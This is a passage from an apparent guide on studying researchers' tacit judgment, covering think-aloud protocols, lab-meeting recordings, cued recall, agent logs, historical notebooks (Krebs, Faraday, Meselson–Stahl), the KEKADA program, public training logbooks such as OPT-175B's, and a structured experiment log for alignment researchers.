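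Models have improved greatly since then, but research talk is much harder to code. The Game of 24 has four operations and a single goal, so software can catch an arithmetic error. No similar check would catch a model that coded "it's just mush" as a hypothesis. An alignment team would still have to code a sample by hand and measure how well the model's codes agree with it.

The study also had a silent group of 60 people, who solved 53 percent of their problems. People thinking aloud solved 49 percent of the same problems, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.067), and took about seven seconds longer on average. The same problems were hard for both groups, so speaking apparently didn't change how people approached them.

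Speech revealed differences between failures that answers alone could not. Of the people who failed problems that can be solved only by division, 47 percent never tried dividing, as far as the recordings show. Many had evidently not thought of it, whereas others had divided the wrong numbers. An analyst would want to make the same distinction about a researcher who missed an artifact. A checklist might help a researcher who never thought of the scoring rule, but one who considered the rule and wrongly dismissed it has a different problem.

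In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) measured what speech adds to a record of choices. Seventy-two people each made 19 choices between pairs of gambles while thinking aloud. A language model wrote small programs to predict each person's choices, using either the choices alone or the choices and the transcripts. The researchers scored the programs on ten choices the model had not seen.

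On average, the transcripts significantly improved predictions, but only 43 of the 72 people had a better-fitting program with them. For 50 people, the best program found with transcripts belonged to a different family from the best one found without them. Often, the change was from programs that work out the value of each gamble and compare the two directly to programs that first transform and combine the gains, losses and probabilities within each gamble. Such differences matter for research judgment, since two people can choose the same experiment for different reasons. Some of the changes of family may be due to chance, though, because Xie and colleagues don't report how often the family changed when they repeated the search with the same data.

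### What goes unsaid

Ericsson and Simon found that people thinking aloud say less or stop talking under a heavy mental load, so the recording may contain the least speech at the difficult moments that most interest the analyst. A long pause is still informative, and the analyst can mark it and ask about it first when the task ends.

Think-aloud reports of visual work also have large gaps. People who noticed relationships in geometry problems or interpreted complicated pictures usually voiced their conclusions without any steps in between. Chess grandmasters often didn't say why a move had occurred to them. Thinking aloud is therefore weakest for the quick decisions that the recognition-primed model describes best. But Ericsson and Simon maintained in 1998 that experts can still access much of their thinking and that they voice their plans and evaluations. Both claims can be true, since a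 grandmaster may be unable to say where a move came from but still talk through what would happen after it. A researcher looking at a plot might say "that's weird", fall silent, and then explain in detail how to check it.

A session of an hour or two also can't capture a decision that takes two weeks. Alignment researchers start a training run, work on something else while they wait, and may change their minds about the project on the way home. Ericsson and Simon discuss a similar gap in scientists' accounts of sudden inspiration. Scientists who have supposedly put a problem aside probably return to it briefly during other activities and have trouble recalling those moments later. Researchers could catch more of this by thinking aloud throughout their everyday computer work, but they would have to keep it up for weeks.

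People also don't mention steps that have become automatic. In a 1935 experiment by Rees and Israel, people solved a long series of anagrams, all scrambled in the same simple way. They came to rely on the pattern, even when a word had another solution, without reporting that there was a pattern. When the experimenters used a more complicated rearrangement, people noticed it. An analyst could try something similar with a researcher's routine checks by presenting the logs in an unfamiliar layout, so that the researcher has to search for what they would normally see at a glance.

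## Recording ordinary work and replaying it

To follow a decision that takes two weeks, an analyst has to record researchers' ordinary work instead of giving them a task. The analyst must choose what to record, how much of the working day to cover, and whether researchers should comment as they work or afterwards.

### What to record and for how long

A screen recording shows what a researcher opened, in what order and for how long. In the invented case of the 19 deceptive answers, it might show the researcher reading the scoring rule before the fine-tuning data, but not why the scoring rule seemed the more likely cause. Spoken comments can supply that reason, though asking for reasons may cause reactivity. In meetings, people explain their reasoning anyway because colleagues ask. The version history of documents and code takes no extra effort to record and can go back years, but it omits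 ideas that the researcher rejected before typing anything.

Short recordings can be enough to study small decisions. In *Puzzles and Peculiarities*, Trickett, Schunn and Trafton filmed two astronomers for 53 minutes and a physicist for 15 as they analysed their own data. The physicist had practised thinking aloud, while the astronomers just talked to each other. The astronomers noticed an anomaly about every six minutes and the physicist about every four. All three kept coming back to anomalies, mentioning them at least three times as often as features they had expected. But a single session can't show how someone's opinion of a whole project changes.

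### A year in four laboratories

Dunbar, one of the psychologists behind the BigTrak experiments, also carried out a much longer study. *How scientists think* describes the year he spent with four molecular biology laboratories at a major US university. The laboratories studied subjects such as HIV, parasites and the genes of an unusual bacterium, and the largest had 31 members besides its head.

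Dunbar spent the first four months sitting in the laboratories, reading drafts and grant proposals, and looking for where new ideas came up. They often came up in the weekly meeting, where one scientist presented recent results and the others questioned them. He found that interviews, papers and laboratory notebooks gave a less accurate picture, so he recorded the meetings. He also interviewed the presenter before each meeting about hypotheses and plans, and afterwards about what had changed. He followed 19 projects that had just started or were about to, so he already had recordings when two of them unexpectedly led to discoveries.

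Results often surprised these scientists. In four meetings of the largest laboratory, Dunbar and his student Lisa Baker counted 70 results, 30 of which came from exploratory experiments with no prediction. Of the other 40, 22 were expected and 18 (45 percent) were unexpected. *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues, 2004), from the same research programme, reports a similar rate across 12 meetings of three laboratories, where 223 of 417 results (53 percent) were inconsistent with the scientists' predictions.

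The scientists first blamed the method for 196 of those 223 surprises, suspecting, for instance, a wrong incubation temperature, and proposed a theoretical explanation for the other 27. They followed up 154 of the surprises, and 84 happened again. For these 84, they now offered 51 theoretical explanations and 33 methodological ones. Suspecting the method first seems reasonable, since the other 70 did not happen again.

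Scientists could blame the method for an unexpected result without dismissing the result. In the four meetings that Dunbar and Baker studied, the group had 176 exchanges about unexpected results and 23 about expected ones. Scientists did ignore some unexpected results, mainly ones that came early in a project and contradicted only an assumption they had made to get the experiment working.

Alignment researchers could follow the same rule, but at least one follow-up would have to change how the answers are scored. A slip at the laboratory bench may not happen twice, but a scoring rule that misclassifies vague answers as deception will do so every time, so a surprise that recurs under the same scoring rule may still be an artifact.

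Dunbar recorded one discovery as it happened. A postdoctoral researcher presented an experiment on two kinds of immune cell, one thought to attack the heart and the other the joints. Both kinds had turned up in both places, although everyone had assumed that each went only to its own organ. The head of the laboratory asked how this had happened, and the researcher didn't know. The head then asked a narrower question, which was what the two kinds had in common that let them into the heart. The researcher remembered a colleague's experiments and suggested a shared chemical feature. Others built on this until the group concluded that entering an organ and starting the disease there were separate mechanisms.

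One week after the discovery, and again after one, three and nine months, Dunbar asked the researcher how it had come about. The researcher never recalled the comparisons made on the spot, or that several people had reasoned together. An interviewer would probably never have heard about the narrower question, the part of the story a novice could most easily use.

That is only one person's memory, and Dunbar's question was very general, but the other scientists forgot similar things. In 16 meetings, Dunbar's coders found 99 analogies, meaning comparisons that explained or changed an idea. All but two were with other biology, and 37 were with a specific earlier case, which at least 22 times was an experiment from the same laboratory. When Dunbar interviewed the scientists after the meetings, they rarely remembered the analogies. An analyst who relied on their memories might think they had invented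 an experiment when they had adapted one from their own laboratory.

### Replaying the recording

In cued recall, the analyst records someone working, then plays back parts of the recording and asks what they were noticing and thinking. The analyst asks why they did things last, for the same reason as in a think-aloud session. The person can work in silence, and the recording supplies the order of events. Cued recall should therefore be more reliable than asking people to re-enact their work, as the reverse engineers did, because they can't leave out a wrong turn that the recording shows. Dunbar does not report playing the tape back to the researcher who had forgotten.

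The analyst has to choose which parts to play. Promising parts include long pauses, returns to a file the researcher had already closed, and training runs the researcher stopped early. In the think-aloud example, the researcher said "not retraining yet" without giving a reason. The analyst could start the playback a minute earlier, stop it at those words and ask what the researcher had in mind.

A recording shows what someone did but not what they thought. When people watch themselves, they may offer a plausible motive instead of a memory, as Nisbett and Wilson warned, and they already know how the work turned out. An analyst can reduce both problems by replaying the recording the same day, stopping it before the outcome, and asking the person to separate what they remember from what they are inferring now.

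Recordings can also be used to measure how much people misremember. *Recording the Lab*, an unsigned proposal to repeat Dunbar's study with modern tools, suggests asking researchers how they reached a hypothesis and whether anyone objected, then scoring their answers against the transcript. An alignment team could do this with a few recorded meetings, and could test cued recall by playing the recording to half of the participants before questioning them.

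### Talking while working at a computer

*Think-Aloud Computing* (Krosnick, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) compares comments made during work with comments made afterwards, although it doesn't mention a replay. Twelve people from the researchers' own organisation wrote code, made slides or built 3D models. In one 15-minute session they talked while they worked, and in another they described the work afterwards. They made a median of 61 remarks live and 16 afterwards. The live remarks contained more planning, decisions and frustration, while the later ones contained more about what was unfinished. Yet eight people were confident that they had covered everything important when they spoke afterwards, compared with six when they spoke live. The difference is small, but it gives no reason to rely on people's own sense of how complete their account is.

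Twelve other people then did two 25-minute tasks, one with a tool that recorded their speech and one with written notes. Only the speech contained attempts to fix problems, alternatives they had considered, and small decisions they would hardly have thought worth writing down. One person building a 3D model called a slope of 10 degrees "aggressive" and considered 6 or 7 instead. A modeller in the first group had explained that someone who later opens the model needs to know whether a value like this was arbitrary or had to fit another part. An alignment researcher who inherits an evaluation also needs to know whether its cut-off score was arbitrary.

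Speaking took about as much effort as writing. Half of the second group rated each method as low effort, while three people rated speaking as high effort and four rated writing as high effort. People building 3D models disliked switching to another window to write notes, but programmers tended to find written notes less distracting because they were already typing. One modeller liked the breakdown of what had been said but complained that "there was a lot of garbage in there".

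The tool may also have changed how people worked. Its display filled up as they talked about the purpose of their design, which encouraged them to give reasons. Those reasons are useful for documentation, but the encouragement makes the recording a poorer guide to how someone normally decides. The display also pulsed when a person undid several actions in a row, and an analyst could use these repeated undos to find moments worth replaying. Krosnick and colleagues did not test whether anyone else could learn from the recordings.

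### Alignment researchers on video

Some alignment researchers have already recorded themselves. In *Real-Time Research Recording*, Nanda (2022) published a video of himself doing interpretability research, including the parts that went wrong. He was testing whether a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, could work out the order of its input without the usual information about position. He trained a tiny one to repeat the previous item in a sequence, and a two-layer version learned to do it. He spent about 15 minutes of the session on sudden jumps in the model's error during training.

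Five people watched the video together and enjoyed pausing it to predict what would come next, which is close to the exercise Nanda recommends for learning from a mentor. Another viewer realised that they had been plotting parts of networks without any theory of what a network might be doing. Someone else found the probable cause of the jumps. The code that set the size of each training step took the larger of two numbers instead of the smaller, and changing this gave a much smoother curve. Viewers can therefore check an expert's work as well as imitate it. However, these reports came from volunteers, and nobody measured whether anyone's research improved.

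Nanda chose a small, self-contained problem because it would make a good example, and he said he would not have published the video if the session had been too much of a mess. A collection of videos selected this way would contain very few abandoned projects. He estimated that narrating an hour of his normal work would make it take 10 to 20 percent longer.

His research walkthroughs appear in *The Best Tacit Knowledge Videos on Every Subject*, a list last updated in August 2024 that also covers subjects such as mathematics, cooking and carpentry. The compiler defines tacit knowledge as knowledge that "can't properly be transmitted via verbal or written instruction", although many of the videos consist largely of someone explaining things aloud. The compiler asked contributors to say why the person in a video was credible, but accepted videos without that information and did not ask whether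 anyone had learned from them. In Transformer Circuits' *Transformer Circuit Videos*, interpretability researchers discuss their early, rough thinking as they might at a group meeting, but viewers don't see the work itself.

Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher whose videos are also on the list, has doubts about the practice. In *Could streaming help convey tacit knowledge?*, he describes broadcasting three of his working sessions. He found it easy to concentrate for more than five hours, but could not think a problem over while narrating. When he got stuck, he felt pressure to give up or change approach sooner than usual, although he has often solved problems by persisting for hours or weeks. An analyst studying when researchers abandon an idea would therefore be observing a decision that the recording had sped up.

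Matuschak also wonders whether viewers who say they learned something are deluding themselves, and suspects that they learn very little per minute. The five people who paused Nanda's video to make predictions at least had a way to find out what they didn't know. An analyst could save viewers time by cutting a long recording down to its decision points and asking them to predict each decision.

Soon after Nanda published his session, a software engineer at Google posted a much more ambitious proposal on a forum. Alignment researchers would save their document histories and messages, along with recordings of their screens, keystrokes, meetings and spoken commentary, for developers to use later in training AI models to do alignment research. The engineer thought document histories were among the most promising sources, because researchers already had plenty of them, and that commentary would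 probably take the most work to collect. The engineer also suggested that one organisation might eventually provide the tools and set standards.

There is no public sign that anyone set up the proposed organisation or built a shared collection of alignment researchers' screen and keystroke recordings, though a company could have collected such data privately. The public has only scattered videos that researchers chose to make. Even if carried out, the proposal would not have been enough for a study of judgment. It aimed to collect examples that a model could imitate, and a model can learn to imitate a choice without anyone finding out why the researcher made it.

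### When agents run the experiments

AI agents have since made part of this record a by-product of the work. A researcher who asks an agent to run an experiment has to write the request down, and usually writes down corrections too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives an idea of how much researchers now delegate. It estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour tasks (measured by how long a person would take) that researchers gave them without help, up from 23 percent in March. These success rates cover only the work researchers chose to delegate, so they don't measure the share of all research that agents do.

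In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex programming tasks for running finished models. If agents watch the training runs, analysts will have fewer chances to find out what makes an expert stop one early.

The log below is invented. The researcher with the 19 deceptive answers has given the investigation to an agent.

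| Entry in the log | What an analyst can learn from it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction: "rescore the old model's vague answers before anything else" | Which test came first | Why it came before retraining |
| Correction, 40 minutes into a run: "stop, match the text length" | The researcher saw a flaw in the comparison | Whether a partial result revealed it |
| Rejection of a report: "this isn't deception, redo" | The researcher disagreed with the label | Which answers settled it, and what would count as deception |
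| Acceptance of the next report after 12 seconds, with no comment | The researcher let the result stand | Whether they checked anything |
| No reply to one of three suggested experiments | The researcher didn't pursue it | Whether they rejected it or overlooked it |

Silent acceptance is the hardest of these to interpret. When a programming assistant filled in code for Nanda in his video, a viewer had the same difficulty and asked him to explain what it had written and why he wanted it. Nanda wondered whether to turn the assistant off, but a researcher whose agents run whole experiments can't easily do that.

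To limit reactivity, an analyst could ask for reasons for only a random one in ten acceptances and rejections, or use the log to choose moments for cued recall at the end of the day. The log should include each of the agent's reports exactly as the researcher saw it, since the researcher was reacting to the wording as well as the result. If the agent's summary includes a reason for the researcher's choice, the analyst should count it as evidence only if the researcher also gave that reason.

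Logs could also reveal some cues that researchers use but can't report. Suppose a researcher accepts or rejects 200 reports in a month, and rejects most of those without a repeated run but few of the others. An analyst can see that pattern even if the researcher, like the shoppers choosing stockings, never mentions it. The analyst would still need to check whether the missing run is the reason for the rejections, perhaps by showing the researcher two versions of a report that are identical except that one includes a repeated run.

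### Cameras, consent and coding time

Matuschak vaguely felt that he was performing during his broadcasts, and he thought this would make him afraid to try anything difficult or strange. A private recording should be less inhibiting. Trickett and colleagues told their scientists to work as if the camera weren't there, and did not interrupt them. Both choices are sensible, though people can't forget a camera just because they are told to.

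Confidentiality can make the results less useful even when everyone cooperates. The four laboratories gave Dunbar free access to their meetings, drafts and grant proposals. But to keep the laboratory with the immune-cell discovery anonymous, he had to change the names of the diseases and blur details that had been critical to the discussion. His readers can follow how the group reasoned but can't learn the cues it relied on. An AI company could avoid this by keeping its recordings in-house and using them to train its own staff, though nobody outside the company could then learn from them.

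Everyone in a recorded meeting has to consent, and a junior researcher may not feel free to refuse once the head of the team has agreed. *Recording the Lab* suggests that people opt in to each recording and can edit or delete their own contributions. They would probably delete some of the embarrassing mistakes an analyst most wants to study, but without that option they might not voice those mistakes at all. Permission to study a recording should also be separate from permission to train an AI model on it.

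Analysis usually takes far longer than recording. The astronomers' 53 minutes contained 649 relevant segments, or about 12 a minute. If a coder spent 20 seconds on each, an hour of recording would take four hours to code, or eight with a second coder, not counting transcription or time spent resolving disagreements about codes. Dunbar spent a year with laboratories that met every week, but his count of analogies covers 16 meetings. An alignment team with less time could record whole days, keep the logs, and code only the 15 minutes around each change of plan, plus a few random stretches in case some changes went unnoticed.

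## Reconstructing reasoning from notebooks, diaries and logs

A researcher's dated notes provide some record of decisions that nobody filmed. The analyst doesn't have to produce these notes, and they may cover decades. Dunbar found notebooks a less accurate guide than laboratory meetings, which he was able to attend. Historians of science usually have to rely on notebooks, and cognitive scientists have used the historians' work to test theories of how researchers think.

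### From dated entries to decisions

The method comes down to five steps:

1. Put the entries in order. Where dates are missing, other evidence may help. Researchers have dated some of the physicist Michael Faraday's loose index sheets from watermarks in the paper.
2. Pick a date and work out what the researcher knew by then.
3. List the next steps that were open to the researcher, given the equipment, money and ideas of the time.
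4. Propose a reason for the step the researcher took.
5. Check that reason against later entries. Someone who tried a substance because of its structure, for instance, should soon try others with a similar structure.

An analyst who already knows how the research ended may see every experiment as a step towards that ending, which makes it hard to work out what the researcher knew at the time. Times Higher Education's *In search of that Eureka moment*, a review of a posthumous book by the historian Frederic Holmes, raises the question of whether all history of this kind suffers from hindsight. Holmes thought that a day-by-day account could partly avoid the problem, as long as the historian didn't compress it. In *Laboratory Notebooks*, he also advised historians to trace how thought, observation and experiment influenced one another rather than look for single moments of insight.

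### Krebs and the expensive amino acid

Holmes's best-known case is the discovery of how the liver makes urea, the compound in which mammals excrete most of their waste nitrogen. By 1931 biochemists knew that the liver makes it from ammonia and from amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, but they didn't know the reactions. According to *Krebs, Hans Adolf*, an encyclopedia biography, Hans Krebs, a doctor and biochemist in Freiburg, began putting thin slices of liver in solution in July 1931, adding various substances and measuring how fast urea appeared, and he soon handed most of the daily work to a medical student, Kurt Henseleit.

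Until October their experiments only confirmed what biochemists already believed. In November they tested several amino acids and some products of carbohydrate metabolism, and in one experiment they included ornithine, an uncommon amino acid. With ammonia present, ornithine raised the rate dramatically, which nothing else had done. By February 1932 Krebs had established that the effect was specific to ornithine and that a very small amount was enough, so ornithine was acting as a catalyst. He also knew that the liver splits another amino acid, arginine, into ornithine and urea, but he couldn't see how the two facts fitted together until late March or early April:

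ornithine + 2 NH₃ + CO₂ → arginine + 2 H₂O

arginine + H₂O → ornithine + urea

The second reaction regenerates the ornithine that the first one uses, so it can be used again. Krebs realised that the first reaction must take more than one step, since four molecules are unlikely to react all at once, and he soon identified citrulline as one of the intermediates.

The notes do not explain why Krebs and Henseleit tried ornithine at all. In *Historians and Contemporary Scientific Biography*, Holmes describes his attempt to find out. He had been interviewing Krebs for two years when, in 1978, Krebs recovered the notebook from the widow of the assistant who had done many of the experiments. The two men went through it together. Krebs said that he had tested all sorts of substances "without any too specific ideas", and that the order may sometimes have depended on what was in stock.

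Holmes doubted this. The notebook showed that Krebs had concentrated on a few common amino acids under varied conditions rather than working through a long list. An entry named the supplier of the ornithine, so Holmes obtained the company's 1932 catalogue and found that ornithine was one of its most expensive amino acids. Krebs had a very tight budget and had not yet tried many cheaper ones. Holmes also remembered that Krebs had briefly suspected that one of urea's two nitrogen atoms came from ammonia and the other directly from an amino acid. Ornithine has a second nitrogen atom that it could donate, so Holmes conjectured that this idea had led Krebs to try it.

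Krebs read the conjecture in print and replied in 1980 that, as far as he could recall, he had had no "particular hunch". In his later book Holmes left the question open, since Krebs might have had a small sample on hand for some forgotten reason.

That verdict seems right. The price list is good evidence against a casual purchase, but it dates from the year after the experiment and can't rule out a gift or a leftover. Later entries don't help either, because once ornithine had worked so well, Krebs would have tested its chemical relatives whatever his original reason. A surprising result can make it impossible to recover why someone ran the experiment. The encyclopedia biography in effect describes ornithine as almost an afterthought, which favours Krebs's version, and it doesn't mention the dispute.

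Holmes found a sharper conflict between memory and record in the work of Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl, who showed in 1957 how DNA copies itself. They grew bacteria on heavy nitrogen, switched them to ordinary nitrogen, and spun the DNA in a centrifuge so that heavy, half-heavy and light molecules settled in separate bands. Thirty years later Meselson told Holmes that he had mixed up the tubes on the first attempt. He said he had seen three sharp bands where there should have been two, known at once that the middle one answered their question, and run yelling across the street to a party.

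The original notebook had disappeared, but in 1992 Meselson recovered the centrifuge log and the films, which confirmed that there had been a flawed first attempt. The film that best fits his story has only two bands, with the middle one missing, but a sketch beside the log entry, apparently in Meselson's hand, shows three. Holmes suggests that Meselson drew the bands he expected while he waited, and later swapped the expectation and the result in his memory. Holmes admits that this explanation has a serious flaw, because a film without the middle band would not have settled anything. The sketch is still unusually valuable because it is probably a prediction that someone recorded before seeing the result.

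### A program that retraces the path

Deepak Kulkarni and Herbert Simon, Ericsson's collaborator on thinking aloud, turned Holmes's history into a computer program called KEKADA. *Experimentation in Machine Discovery* (Kulkarni and Simon, 1990) describes the program's 43 rules of thumb, each of which pairs a condition with an action. The program searches through both hypotheses and experiments. Before each experiment, some of the rules set an expected range for the result, such as a urea formation rate between 2 and 10. The user then types in what happened. If the rate was 20, the program abandons its current goal and starts again from the surprising result.

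Its main ways of following up a surprise are to:

- change the apparatus or conditions to make the effect larger;
- divide the process into parts and find out which part is behaving unexpectedly;
- test other members of the same class of substances;
- leave out one ingredient at a time to see which are necessary;
- look for another anomaly that involves the same substance, and for a mechanism that connects the two.

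Kulkarni and Simon work through a run based on a later discovery by Krebs. They gave the program one surprising finding, that ornithine produces ammonia in kidney slices, along with background chemistry and three reactions that biochemists had proposed. The program failed to magnify the effect, then tested other amino acids and found that they produced ammonia too. To check one of the proposed reactions, it chose alanine, which is reactive and cheap. When it reached glutamic acid, one of the products formed at a rate below the expected range, so the program stopped its survey to investigate.

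Adding arsenite raised the amount of ammonia, which should have stayed the same. The program first checked whether related acids behaved the same way. They didn't, so it tested whether ammonia was combining with something in the mixture. Glutamic acid and ammonia together produced glutamine, which nobody had known to play any part in metabolism.

KEKADA also rediscovered the urea cycle, and Kulkarni and Simon report that its behaviour matched Krebs's very well. In the glutamine run, however, KEKADA's rules made it pursue an anomaly with glutamic acid immediately. According to *Krebs, Hans Adolf*, Krebs noticed that glutamic acid was unusual while he was still in Freiburg, which he left in June 1933, but he didn't pursue it until the autumn of 1934. The Nazis had forced him out of his post and he had other projects, so the delay may have had little to do with his scientific judgment. Still,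 a program that always pursues the newest surprise can reproduce the order of a scientist's ideas without reproducing their decisions about what to postpone.

One of KEKADA's rules is also relevant to the ornithine puzzle. To test whether an effect extends to a whole class of substances, the program picks members of the class by cost and availability. Krebs described his own choices similarly, but given Holmes's price list, the program would probably have tested ornithine late.

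The larger difficulty is that Kulkarni and Simon wrote the rules after reading the record. In *The processes of scientific discovery*, their 1988 paper on the urea work, they acknowledged that Holmes's detailed history had made the project possible. Rules drawn from that history would be expected to lead to the same place. Simon's agreement with Holmes therefore can't count as independent confirmation, although the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Computational History Science* describes the studies of the urea cycle by Holmes, Simon and Gerd Graßhoff as independent. Graßhoff analysed the notebooks himself. He and a colleague later applied a rival model to the same discovery and took a rather negative view of KEKADA.

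Kulkarni and Simon have a fair answer to the suspicion that they had copied Krebs's notebook into a program, which is that the rules are general. None is specific to a single problem such as urea synthesis, 28 of the 43 aren't even specific to a field, and the program used 31 of them on more than one task. It rediscovered the chemical structure of common alcohol and Faraday's discovery that magnetism can produce electric current with the same set. But all these problems had known answers, and the programmers decided what background knowledge each run would start with. KEKADA therefore shows that a few fairly simple rules are enough to get from a surprise to a discovery, but not that Krebs used those rules. Kulkarni and Simon found that scientists use many others, and concluded that the program would not make a good experimental scientist.

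In a stricter test, an analyst would write rules from the first half of the notebook, then use them to predict each decision in the second half. Suppose the researcher chose among four equally plausible experiments at each of ten later decision points. An analyst who guessed would get 2.5 right on average and six or more right only about 2 percent of the time, so six correct predictions would be real evidence for the rules. Someone other than the analyst should list the four options at each point, without knowing which one the researcher chose.

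### Faraday's failures and his hands

Faraday left researchers far more material than Krebs did. He recorded roughly 30,000 experiments, including a huge number of failures. In 1831 he wound two coils of wire on an iron ring and found that turning a current on or off in one coil produced a brief current in the other. Over the next ten weeks he ran more than 100 experiments on the new effect. Tweney and Hoffner, in *Understanding the Microstructure of Science*, treated the diary entries for those weeks like a think-aloud protocol. They divided the text into segments and coded each as an idea or observation, an action (such as doing, inferring or comparing), or a combination.

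They drew the results as a graph that moves right when Faraday observed something new and down when he didn't. If he judged an observation to be spurious, then or later, the graph jumps back to the last sound one. The line moves quickly to the right at first, hardly at all in the middle, right again towards the end, and finally straight down. It has very few branches. If a line of experiments didn't produce something new very quickly, Faraday dropped it and tried another. He did not work through a set of possibilities and eliminate dead ends, as people solving laboratory puzzles often do.

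Faraday's impatience is partly inferred from the points where his diary stops mentioning a line of work. Tweney and Hoffner strongly doubted that the diary was complete, so he may have gone on thinking about a line after he stopped writing about it. An alignment researcher deciding whether to give up on an approach therefore can't use the diary to learn exactly how quickly Faraday gave up on his. Tweney and Hoffner's two coders agreed on more than 90 percent of the segment boundaries but only about 60 percent of the specific types of action. Repeated attempts to improve the categories didn't help, probably because a coder needs to know the physics and Faraday's goals to tell an inference from a comparison. Coding alignment researchers' notes would probably also require people who know the field.

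Faraday's diary is also good evidence of work done by hand. *The Continuity of Scientific Discovery and Its Communication* (Gross, 2009) follows two days in September 1821, when Faraday was studying how a current-carrying wire moves a magnetic needle. On the first day he noted where the wire attracted and repelled the needle. Looking more closely, he found four such positions for each pole, two of attraction and two of repulsion, and drew them from above. He then redrew them as points on a circle and wrote that they indicated circular motion, though he had not yet seen anything go round.

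At first he couldn't produce the motion. He rearranged the apparatus, floating a wire on a cork so that its lower end could move through mercury around the magnet, and the wire revolved. He called the result "very satisfactory" but planned a better apparatus. The next day he fixed a magnet upright in wax at the bottom of a deep basin of mercury.

The drawings were part of the reasoning, since the circle appears in a drawing before it appears in the apparatus. Gross draws on David Gooding, who studied Faraday's experiments closely and calls these early ways of seeing an effect "construals". Gooding argues that nobody can understand a construal apart from the handling of equipment that produced it. So although the diary shows how Faraday changed his apparatus, a reader may have to rebuild it to find out why the first version failed. Similarly, an interpretability researcher may rescale a plot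 five times before seeing a pattern, and usually saves only the fifth plot.

### What the published paper leaves out

Faraday's paper on the 1821 experiments follows a different order from his diary. He considered himself "at liberty to rearrange" events so that readers would quickly reach what he thought was the correct view. He also left out diagrams of the apparatus, then added them in the second of two addenda. Still not fully satisfied, he sent colleagues a pocket-sized version of the device, evidently because he didn't trust words to convey the handwork.

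Meselson and Stahl were equally open about tidying up their account. In a 1965 memoir they wrote that their second and third experiments had worked beautifully, "so we renumbered them 1 and 2". Neither paper misled anyone about nature, but a novice who learned from such papers how research is done would conclude that good experimenters get a clean result the first time.

### The logbook of OPT-175B

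Machine-learning teams have published a few similar records. The best known is from OPT-175B, a language model that Meta trained on 992 processors and released in 2022. The model has 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Meta said in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* that it was releasing its development notes, including the full daily logbook, to help other researchers build on the work.

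Outsiders have learned things from these records that the company didn't intend to disclose. *OPT-175B*, a set of notes on the project, calculates that the training job was running only 52 to 59 percent of the time. It also notes that the main logbook refers to a "cloud" provider, while a companion logbook has "azure" in the names of the same tools, which points to Microsoft's cloud service. The difference suggests that someone edited the main logbook before release, as an AI company probably always will. Holmes did similar detective work with a supplier's catalogue.

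Besides hardware failures, the engineers had to deal with divergence, when a model's loss (its prediction error) climbs and doesn't come back down. They could stop the run, return to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from an earlier moment), and change a setting before continuing. A summary of the team's paper, *OPT Open Pre-trained Transformer Language Models*, describes these steps and the signs the engineers used, including the loss scalar, a number that training software adjusts automatically to keep very small values from being rounded to zero. Divergences tended to come with a collapse of the loss scalar to zero and a jump in the size of the numbers in the model's last layer.

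The table lists what the summary preserves about a single divergence and what an analyst would want from that day's logbook entry.

| Decision | Reason or cue given | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and go back | The loss had diverged | How long the engineers waited for it to recover unaided |
| Choose a checkpoint | The loss scalar was still healthy there (at least 1.0) | Which other checkpoints they considered, and how they settled on 1.0 |
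| Lower the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the model | This had allowed the run to recover | Why they chose that amount, and what they would have tried next |
| Early in training, cut the limit on the size of an update signal from 1.0 to 0.3 | To make training more stable | Why 0.3, and whether they changed anything else at the time |

A novice could use the loss scalar rule straight away because it contains a cue and a threshold. The recoveries are harder to learn from. The engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate at the same time, so a successful restart doesn't show which change mattered. The summary also condenses many separate divergences into one recipe, much as Faraday's paper condensed a circuitous route into a short one.

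An episode from BigScience, another project with public logs, is easier to date. Its engineers halved the learning rate from 0.00006 to 0.00003, which helped until the loss spiked at step 11,500. The run took about 2,000 steps to recover, after which the engineers put that approach on hold and tried others. The slow recovery is the obvious reason, but they may also have had a more promising idea by then or needed the processors for something else.

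ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) lists public logbooks of training runs from 2021 to 2023 and recommends them as one of the best ways to learn about instabilities and settings. These logs are mostly about keeping a large run going, so even a complete one would contain few decisions about which question to investigate. Thomas Kwa's research journal is a more relevant public record for alignment.

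### A log that keeps the reasons

Researchers could save a later analyst much of this reconstruction by writing a few more lines before each experiment. The example below continues the invented case in which deceptive answers rose from 4 to 19. The researcher is now checking whether the scorer wrongly marks vague answers as deceptive.

| Field | When to write it | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Before | Does the scorer mark vague answers as deceptive? |
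| Expectation | Before | If so, at least 3 of the old model's 4 flagged answers are vague, and at most 5 of the 96 that passed |
| Alternatives | Before | Fine-tune again with a new seed (takes a day, and no use if the scorer is broken); ask a colleague to rescore all 19 (colleague away until Thursday) |
| Choice and reason | Before | Sort the old model's answers by hand. Takes an hour and might save the retraining |
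| Result | After | All 4 flagged answers are vague, but so are 22 that passed |
| Surprise | After | Yes: 22, not 5. The scorer lets most vague answers through |
| Next step | After | Compare the vague answers that passed with the 4 that didn't |

The expectation needs a range, as in KEKADA, because otherwise the researcher can decide afterwards that the result was roughly what they had expected. Here, someone who had written only "flagged answers will be vague" would have counted the result as a success and might have attributed the whole rise to the scorer.

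Researchers should record the alternatives they considered in the same entry as the choice they made. Faraday kept many of his ideas for future experiments in undated notebooks and on loose slips, so it is hard to tell which ones he had in mind on a given day. But he numbered the entries in his main diary in one sequence from 1832 to 1860, reaching 16,041, and researchers should number their log entries the same way. If an entry turns out to be wrong, they should add a correction and leave the original unchanged. They should also keep each plot as they first saw it.

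Filling in these fields will change some decisions. Tweney and Hoffner thought it very likely that keeping a diary affects the behaviour it records. A researcher who has to name an alternative may realise it is better, which most teams would welcome. As with agent logs, an analyst who wants to study decisions as they are ordinarily made could ask for full entries on a random sample of experiments and only the date, settings and result for the rest.

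Researchers should also be free to write "no particular reason", since an invented reason is worse than none. Holmes would have learned more from a few words written in November 1931, such as "had some in stock" or "try one with two nitrogens", than he did from the price list.

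## Interviewing researchers about pivots and abandoned directions

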